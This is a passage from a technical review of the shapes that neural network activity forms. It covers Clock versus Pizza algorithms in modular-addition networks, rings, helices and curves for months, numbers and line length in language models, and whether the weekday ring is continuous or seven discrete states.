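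The Pizza algorithm needs no multiplication. It adds the two points on the circle as vectors, which gives

2 cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2)).

The direction of this vector depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its length depends on their difference. The factor in front can be negative, so the vector may point in the opposite direction, but the network can correct for this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The score for an answer c is |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c). The correct answer gets the highest score, but all the scores are close to zero when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock with f = 1, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, 8 and 10, but both land exactly at the centre.

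The combined vectors form a ring in the Clock account and fill a disc in the Pizza account, so the number of holes should distinguish the two algorithms.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant and so could not multiply. They isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and tested two formulas against its scores instead of counting holes. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%, consistent with each circle failing on nearly opposite pairs and the others compensating. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles.

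Zhong and colleagues also introduced two measures to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. It was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the standard one. Distance irrelevance is high when the score of the correct answer doesn't depend on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. They concluded that small changes in design lead networks to learn different algorithms. This seemed to contradict universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms.

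### Why the activity forms a disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. They start from an earlier finding that neurons in the first layer after the inputs are combined closely follow the formula

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

before the ReLU. Neurons in a group share a frequency, but each has its own phases φ and ψ. Expanding both cosines gives

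cos φ cos θₐ − sin φ sin θₐ + cos ψ cos θ_b − sin ψ sin θ_b.

The phases are fixed once training ends, so each neuron's activity in the group is a weighted sum of the same four numbers, cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. The first two give a point on one circle and the last two a point on another, so they trace a torus in four dimensions. If the phases φ and ψ vary independently across at least four neurons, the weights almost certainly form an injective linear map, so the group's activity vectors also form a torus.

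If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula simplifies to

cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

The only two numbers left are the coordinates of the vector sum from the Pizza algorithm. Any vector of length up to 2 is a sum of two vectors of length 1, so the activity would fill a disc if a and b could vary continuously.

The disc is the torus with some points merged. Merging (a, b) with (b, a) loses no information, because a + b = b + a. The disc also merges all pairs of exactly opposite points into its centre, which loses information because their sums differ. Neither case allows the ring of the Clock algorithm, which would need neurons of the form cos(θₐ + θ_b + φ).

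The phases must be exactly equal for a true disc. Write them as φ = m + h and ψ = m − h. The neuron's activity is then

cos h [cos(θₐ + m) + cos(θ_b + m)] − sin h [sin(θₐ + m) − sin(θ_b + m)].

The first part is the disc and the second adds new directions. If h varies even slightly among the neurons of a large group, the shape is strictly a very flat torus. With h at about 5 degrees in either direction, the torus is roughly 9% as thick as it is wide. A barcode from a finite set of points would probably show a disc. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can therefore alter the exact topology while hardly affecting the geometry or the network's behaviour.

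### Testing the prediction with n = 59

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four designs. Two were the transformers with constant and standard attention, which are supposed to learn Pizza and Clock respectively. The other two were simpler networks without attention. One adds the vectors for a and b before its first layer, and the other concatenates them (places them side by side).

They first examined one frequency group from each design, using Zhong and colleagues' published Pizza and Clock networks. In these and in the network that adds its inputs, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. By the formula above, a neuron's two phases therefore typically differ by less than about 12 degrees. In the network with concatenated inputs, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for an evenly proportioned torus.

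To compare phases, they trained 703 networks of each design, 2,812 in all. (The appendices give 703 as the number per design, though one sentence in the main text reads as if it were the total.) For each neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b, so its pair lies on the diagonal of the 59 × 59 input grid.

The pairs lay on the diagonal when the inputs were added and were scattered across the grid when the inputs were concatenated. In the two transformers, which used different kinds of attention, the pairs lay close to the diagonal with a modest spread. The difference between the transformers was small but statistically significant, with a statistical distance of 0.034, where zero means identical distributions. The distance between either transformer and the network with concatenated inputs was 0.17 to 0.20.

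For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers from all 3,481 input pairs, using 100 random starts for each design with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, the standard transformers, the constant-attention transformers and the networks with added inputs mostly formed discs, while the networks with concatenated inputs formed a torus. In later layers, the discs either remained discs or became circles, and the torus turned directly into a circle. The standard transformers had somewhat fewer discs in later layers than the constant-attention ones.

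Some of the later discs are probably errors. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that every disc they checked by hand in the final scores was a ring whose hole was too small for persistent homology to detect.

The Pizza formula shows how this can happen. For one frequency, the scores place each pair at a distance |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| from the centre. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and the smallest distance is cos(88.5°) ≈ 0.027, compared with 1 at the rim. With straight-line distances, the hole in the middle closes at a scale of √3 × 0.027 ≈ 0.046, before neighbouring points on the rim join at 0.106.

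It isn't clear that the hole should count in this idealized case. If a and b could take any value on the circle, some pairs would be exactly opposite and the hole would disappear. The 3,481 points therefore form a ring, but the continuous shape they suggest is a disc. For classifying the network, the width of the ring is more informative than its Betti numbers, because it shows how weakly the network responds to nearly opposite pairs.

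### How far does universality extend?

The shared disc removes one argument against universality. Zhong and colleagues' Clock network lacks the ring that their account predicts at this stage, and so do hundreds of newly trained networks. But networks that share a disc may still compute the answer differently. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity for all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, the values for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, but the statistical distance between them was 0.78, which the researchers rate as very strong. They also found that some neurons in the standard transformers add a term that depends on a + b, so attention performs some of the multiplication, although weakly.

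The designs also partly determine the shapes. A network that adds its inputs applies the same weights to both, so φ and ψ must be equal and the disc is guaranteed before training. Constant attention, which weights both inputs equally, nearly forces φ and ψ to be equal too. A network that concatenates its inputs has separate weights for each, so φ and ψ can differ. The standard transformer is the most informative case because it could have departed much further from the disc than it did.

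To include the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks may learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. The disc is a projection of the torus, since adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives the vector sum. But being related by a projection is a much weaker kind of sameness than homeomorphism. The torus and the disc have different Betti numbers, and a projection can flatten the torus to a line segment or a point. The suggestion is testable only if it also specifies which projections a given design will produce, as the formula with φ and ψ does here.

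The evidence comes from one task and one value of n, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues name the restriction to modular addition as a notable limitation. Even on this task, Zhong and colleagues found some networks that arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. Where circles recur, they come from the task or the data, since modular addition is cyclic and edges in photographs occur in every direction. We can expect different networks to share a shape when the problem has a strong symmetry of this kind, but that gives little reason to expect a shared shape for other problems.

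## Which shapes have been found in language models?

Activity in language models forms rings, helices and other curves for concepts such as months and numbers. These models are trained only to predict the next piece of a text, and researchers don't program in the facts that months repeat or that numbers have an order. The circles in modular-addition networks, by contrast, come from a task that researchers chose.

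### The residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps an activity vector for each one. Each layer adds two updates to this vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most of the shapes below consist of residual-stream vectors that one layer produces for many prompts.

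These vectors carry information about many things at once, which can hide the shape of a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that helps to separate this information. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of cold weather.

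### Rings for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for representations that need more than one dimension. They grouped features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the model's activity from one group at a time and plotted the results. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a ring in one group, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had rings for days and months.

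The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, which set the ring's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. It has a hole only if one leaves out the weakest vectors, as with the cone that head-direction cells form in slow-wave sleep.

A ring could be two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore checked whether any choice of axes makes the two coordinates independent. The coordinates of a true ring are never independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two values. They also checked whether the activity is often near zero along some axis, as it would be if the two features were rarely active together. On the two tests combined, the three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups.

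To test whether models use the rings, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers then replaced a vector's position on the ring with that of another day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it. The vectors for the seven days also form separate clusters, so it is unclear whether the weekday ring is a continuous curve.

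### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its vectors. The clearest short patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10, so they track whether a number is even and what its last digit is. For numbers below 100, one direction also increased steadily with the number. The researchers combined these findings in the formula

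h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where h(a) is the vector for the number a and C is a matrix fitted to the data. With a single period, this describes a helix like a coiled spring, because the cosine and sine go round while a moves along the axis. With four periods, the curve winds around four circles at once.

To test the formula, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, inserted the vector that the formula gives for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. In the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the same number of principal components, so the vectors for numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

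The helix is an open curve only because of its linear term. Without that term, all four circles return to their starting points after 100 steps and the curve closes into a loop. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested this closed version, which raised the score by 6.83. The two versions have different Betti numbers but almost the same effect on the model's answers.

### A curve for the length of a line

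Some documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped text at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's layer-2 vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which form a single twisting curve with two ends.

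Storing the count along a curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring values apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. On a straight line, the vectors at one end would have to be far longer than those at the other to keep 150 values distinguishable.

The bend also helps the model compare the count with the line width. The model has a matching curve for line widths, and certain parts of its attention mechanism rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These parts respond strongly when the line is almost full. This method needs more than one dimension because a linear map can stretch a one-dimensional code but can't rotate it.

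Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the curve. When they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

Imposing such a shape on a model may be less effective than training it on the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to place its counts on an idealized helix had an average line-break error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for one fine-tuned on line breaking itself.

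### The catalogue so far

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found open curves for letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They also studied shapes that form while a model reads a prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid and gave the model the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring points. The model's vectors for the words took on the layout of the grid. When they rolled the grid into a cylinder, the vectors formed a cylinder.

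*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes curved sheets for places. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) discusses a sphere for objects in the night sky.

| What the model represents | Shape | Closed or open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, months | Ring | Closed | Engels and colleagues |
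| Hues | Ring | Closed | Earlier work cited by Karkada and colleagues |
| Celestial objects | Sphere | Closed | *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* |
| Points on a cylindrical grid | Cylinder | Closed in one direction | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Whole numbers below 100 | Helix with several periods | Open | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Years | Bent curve | Open | Karkada and colleagues |
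| Characters in a line | Twisting curve | Open | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Letters, ages | Bent curve | Open | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| US states | Curved sheet | Open | Karkada and colleagues |

The open curves and the sheet all have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), so counting holes can't tell them apart.

### How word statistics produce a ring

Karkada and colleagues trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. For two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of each word. The number

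Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Word embedding models such as word2vec, simple forerunners of today's language models, give each word one fixed vector. Their coordinates come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate along each axis is its entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

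Suppose the association between any two of the six months January, March, May, July, September and November depends only on how far apart they are in the year. It is 3 for a month with itself, 2 for neighbours (including November and January), 1 for months two places apart and 0 for opposite months. The first row of M is then (3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2), and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

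The list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, but it gives every month the same coordinate. The next two eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle over the year:

(1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87).

Multiplying the first row of M by the cosine gives 3 + 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 4, which is 4 times the cosine's first entry. The other rows also give 4 times the corresponding entry, so the cosine has eigenvalue 4, as does the sine. Using the cosine and sine as coordinates places the months around a regular hexagon, with January at (1, 0) and March at (0.5, 0.87). The ring is round instead of elliptical because the two eigenvalues are equal, and they are equal because the matrix is the same whichever month the cycle starts with.

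One more eigenvector affects the shape, the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. After scaling, the ring has a radius of 1.15 and the alternating term moves the months up and down by 0.41, so the full shape is a ring with ripples. In real data, Karkada and colleagues find the same pattern of one large, slow wave and smaller, faster ones.

Years don't wrap around, since 1900 and 1999 are far apart in history and in text. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for associations that decay exponentially with the time between two years. The leading eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete whole cycles, so the ends of the curve don't meet. This explains why the years in GPT-2 looked like a ring in a two-dimensional plot, although the century has a beginning and an end.

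### Testing the statistical account

The ring of months can be recovered from how often months occur near other words. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a matrix of Wikipedia word co-occurrence statistics and computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions. They left out May, which is also a common verb, and the other eleven months still formed a ring in the right order. Words such as "ski", which tends to occur near "December", and "beach", which tends to occur near "August", supplied the missing information. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

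Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the ring in a different kind of model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers. The months formed a ring in both the raw and the compressed records.

Whether a ring forms also depends on how much the model must compress the data. In a smaller test, the data always had the same 12 cyclically related features, but the autoencoder formed a ring only when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it placed features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, so their barcode contains no loop.

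Prieto and colleagues distinguish these rings from the ones in modular-addition networks. In the training data for modular addition, all pairs of numbers occur together equally often, and the circle forms because the network needs sines and cosines to calculate the answer. A ring in a language model could have either origin, so finding one doesn't show that the model calculates with it.

The statistical theory is exact only for word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. In a language model, the vector for "May" moves towards its place on the ring over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that the word means the month. The theory also can't explain the grids and cylinders that Wurgaft and colleagues produced within a prompt, because the arrangement of the words was unrelated to the training data.

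### Steering along curves and straight lines

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the bend in these curves affects the model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its vectors at layer 28. They averaged the vectors that shared an answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the outputs, which are lists of probabilities for the possible answers. For weekdays, the outputs also form a ring, because the model gives the days next to the right answer a little more probability than the others.

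They then steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, following either the fitted curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the intervening days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and other words sometimes became more likely than any day. The table gives the total distance between the steered outputs and the curve of normal outputs, so lower numbers mean more natural behaviour.

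| Concept | Type of curve | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Closed | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | Closed | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | Open | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | Open | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The researchers also worked backwards from the outputs, searching for paths of activity that would move them along their normal curve, without requiring those paths to follow the activity curve. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the activity curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

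As with Goodfire's simulated car, the bend mattered rather than the number of holes, since steering along the curve helped about as much for open curves as for closed ones. The researchers fitted the curves using the known order of the answers, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could discover the loop from the activity alone.

The car, which Wurgaft and colleagues describe in more detail, also shows how a detected loop could mislead. The model gives similar vectors to the car's two extreme positions, at the wall and at the goal, so the curve nearly closes. Persistent homology could therefore report a loop that the car's range of positions doesn't have.

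The vectors at layer 28 already contain the answer, so steering there tests how the model turns it into words but not how the model computes it.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. A model with a ring of months could instead start at August and rotate by half a turn.

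They located the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the question. A ring of months is present at the token "August" in every layer. At the last token, information about the answer appears right after the addition, but they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

Stronger evidence comes from patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one prompt into another. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, this worked in more than 60% of cases, and the copied activity never made the model more likely to name a month.

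Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a ring of months, but patching them into an addition problem gives different numbers. When the model answered with the wrong month, for example when asked which month is twenty months after October, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

The addition still uses circles, but they are the ones Kantamneni and Tegmark described for numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. On the circle with period 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0. On the circle with period 5, they are at 1 and 3, which gives 4. On the circle with period 10, they are at 6 and 8, which gives 14, or 4 after one full turn. Larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The small circles are useful because nearby numbers are almost at the same place on a large one. For example, 14 and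 15 are close together on the circle with period 100 but opposite each other on the circle with period 2.

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, that do most of this computation. Each neuron corresponds to one period, and the model uses the same neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer only reduced it to 86%. They could also change the answer to a month question by moving the activity around the number circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, so something else may also help determine the answer.

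These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's answers by moving the input month around its ring. The model could convert "August" on the ring to 8, do the addition, and place the answer on a ring again in later layers. The ring would then store the month without taking part in the addition. But Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the addition mechanism is known only from Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues also didn't study subtraction or work out how the model turns 14 into February.

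### Recovering curves from sparse autoencoders

Researchers knew in advance to look for months and numbers. Finding unfamiliar shapes requires a search, and SAE features are a convenient place to start because they don't require a list of concepts. But each feature is a straight direction, so it usually takes several to represent a curve.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which summarizes 2026 work by Usha Bhalla and colleagues, describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface. The researchers saw all three when they trained SAEs on artificial data containing spheres, tori and Möbius strips.

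- In shattering, every point on the shape gets its own feature.
- In compact capture, a few features act as coordinates for the whole shape. A flat ring centred on zero needs at least three, because an SAE can add its directions but not subtract them.
- In dilution, each feature covers a region and neighbouring regions overlap.

SAEs trained on real models show dilution. One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a curve for temperature. Similarly, ten features cover the 150 character counts in Claude, and usually two are active at a time. A researcher who examines these features one by one can label each correctly and still miss the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by the statistical relationships between when they are active, and look at the shape each group forms. This method recovered several curves and surfaces from Llama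 3.1 8B.

*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes an attempt to automate the last step. It grouped SAE features from GPT-2 by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, and rebuilt the activity from each group. For each group, it then kept 20 principal components, computed a barcode and assigned a "ring score", which is high if one loop bar is much longer than the rest.

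Several groups had high scores with nominal p-values below 0.05, but a search through 1,000 groups would produce about 50 such values by chance. One high-scoring group had three fairly long loop bars, but its features responded mostly to the truncated beginnings of texts, with no obvious cycle. The search didn't recover the rings for weekdays or months. No group clearly contained the names of days or months, so the search probably failed before computing the barcodes. According to the write-up, the sample of one million tokens may have been too small, or the ready-made SAE may have been unsuitable.

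Better sampling might recover the known rings, but a search for loops would still miss the open curves for years, ages and character counts.

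## Is the weekday ring a continuum or seven separate states?

A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, even if a model never produces activity between them. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the weekdays with a periodic spline, a smooth curve that must return to its starting point. For letters and ages, they used a spline with two free ends. The weekday curve has a hole because they chose a closed curve, and the model's own representation may not have one. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the same data as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted through them.

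If the ring is continuous, a position between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, such as late Monday night or uncertainty between the two days. Some ordinary inputs should then produce vectors between the days, and moving a vector there by hand should have an intermediate effect. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both predictions in *Spokes, Not a Ring* and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

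### Evidence for a continuum

Because their weekday vectors formed separate clusters, Engels and colleagues looked for inputs that would fall between them. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, as expected if the ring represented continuous time.

Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth steering along their fitted curve also suggests that the ring is a continuum. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, likewise report smooth changes in probability between Wednesday and Thursday. However, they consider it an open problem whether such structures are strictly manifolds, and call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope".

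### Seven minima of sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues' first test relies on an earlier finding. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where small changes to the model's activity hardly affect its output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that real activity vectors lie in such regions, but artificial vectors built from SAE features do not. Low sensitivity to small changes may therefore indicate that a vector resembles those the model normally produces.

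The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They fitted a closed spline through the seven day averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, and steered at the name of the day in layer 2. If a is the original vector, c is the average for the day in the sentence and s is the target point on the ring, the steered vector is

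a + s − c.

This changes the day while keeping whatever else distinguishes the sentence.

When researchers moved around Llama's ring in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only in the final conversion to words. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

They also measured how much a tiny change to the layer-2 vector changes the late-layer vector at the end of the sentence. In Llama, this sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards past the ring like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at the days themselves.

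| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only for movement along the ring, and GPT-2 XL shows little of it.

The seven day names in the vocabulary amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. When the researchers removed the day names from Llama's output (14 tokens, counting each name with and without a leading space), the changes in output became much smaller, but the seven peaks between the days remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than random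 tokens' were.

A step-like response still doesn't prove that the representation is discrete. If a network stored temperature continuously but used it only to choose between "hot" and "cold", its output would also change in steps. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activity, and that the high sensitivity between days might depend on how they drew the curve.

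### Why the layer and the prompt matter

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, help explain why early and late steering give different results. They gradually changed one GPT-2 Large activity vector into another, using pairs of texts that differed only in their last token. For some pairs, the output stayed almost constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost constant again. This jump was sharper when more layers separated the intervention from the measurement. It disappeared when they held the output of the MLP blocks fixed, but holding attention fixed made little difference. Other pairs had no plateaus, so early steering does not always produce steps.

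Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32 so that the model would already have computed the concept. With so few layers left, changes to the vector affect the scores for each word fairly directly. A vector halfway between the answers "Monday" and "Tuesday" can therefore split the probability between them, even if the model represents nothing between the two days.

The two experiments also steered at different places in the text. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened where the model is about to answer, whereas Gupta and colleagues intervened at the day named in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues found both results when they repeated their measurements on Wurgaft's arithmetic questions. Steering the named day at layer 2 gave steps, and steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth change.

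The arithmetic questions may themselves favour discrete states, because they require the name of a day as the answer. Weekday names received 74% of the next-token probability after these questions, compared with 2% in the sentences about everyday events. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the everyday sentences for their main test. *Shape Happens* reports more generally that the shapes formed by concepts of time depend on the task and the prompt.

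### Does the ring represent the time of day?

To test whether positions between days represent times, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. As Engels and colleagues had found, early times shifted the position toward the previous day and late times shifted it toward the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle represented time continuously, midnight would be about halfway between two days, or roughly 26 degrees from each. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

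The model does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation among the average vectors for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. The vectors therefore form something closer to seven parallel copies of a range of hours than to a single timeline in which late Monday runs into early Tuesday.

The researchers then tested whether the small shift along the ring affects the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the day's vector up to halfway towards its neighbour. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the direction that separates late from early times, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the arcs between days to represent the time, at least in these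 prompts.

### Does it represent uncertainty?

A position between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which applies. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. They recorded Llama's layer-28 vector at the final full stop.

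With an even split between two days, the vectors stayed near the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the centre. If uncertainty moved them around the ring, they would lie between the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the average angle to the nearest day's direction hardly changed. The researchers analysed the two groups of vectors separately because averaging them together could give a point between the days, where few individual vectors lay.

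Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave similar results. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly, so the test is weakest for the arcs between those days, which matter most for deciding whether the ring is continuous.

### What natural text shows

There may be other concepts between the days that nobody has thought to test. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799.

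At first the space between days didn't look empty. The vectors for a given day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, and the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. This spread could mean that context moves a day around the ring, or that it shifts all seven days together.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. They then subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors, which removes any shift that all the days share. The spread fell to 0.23 radii and the vectors formed seven distinct clusters, so context had mostly moved the whole ring without rotating it.

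This is good evidence that the name of a weekday seldom produces a vector between two days. But every excerpt ended in one of the seven names, so other inputs might still produce one. Llama also processes text from left to right, so its vector for "Monday" in "Monday night" can't reflect the word "night". A better test would be to record the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the night between Monday and Tuesday".

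### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Inferring a continuous shape from a finite set of words is also a problem for a model's whole vocabulary. A language model gives each token a fixed vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether these vectors could be a sample from a smooth manifold.

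Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. For evenly spread points on a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows in proportion to rᵈ at small distances, so doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. A graph of log count against log r should then be a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

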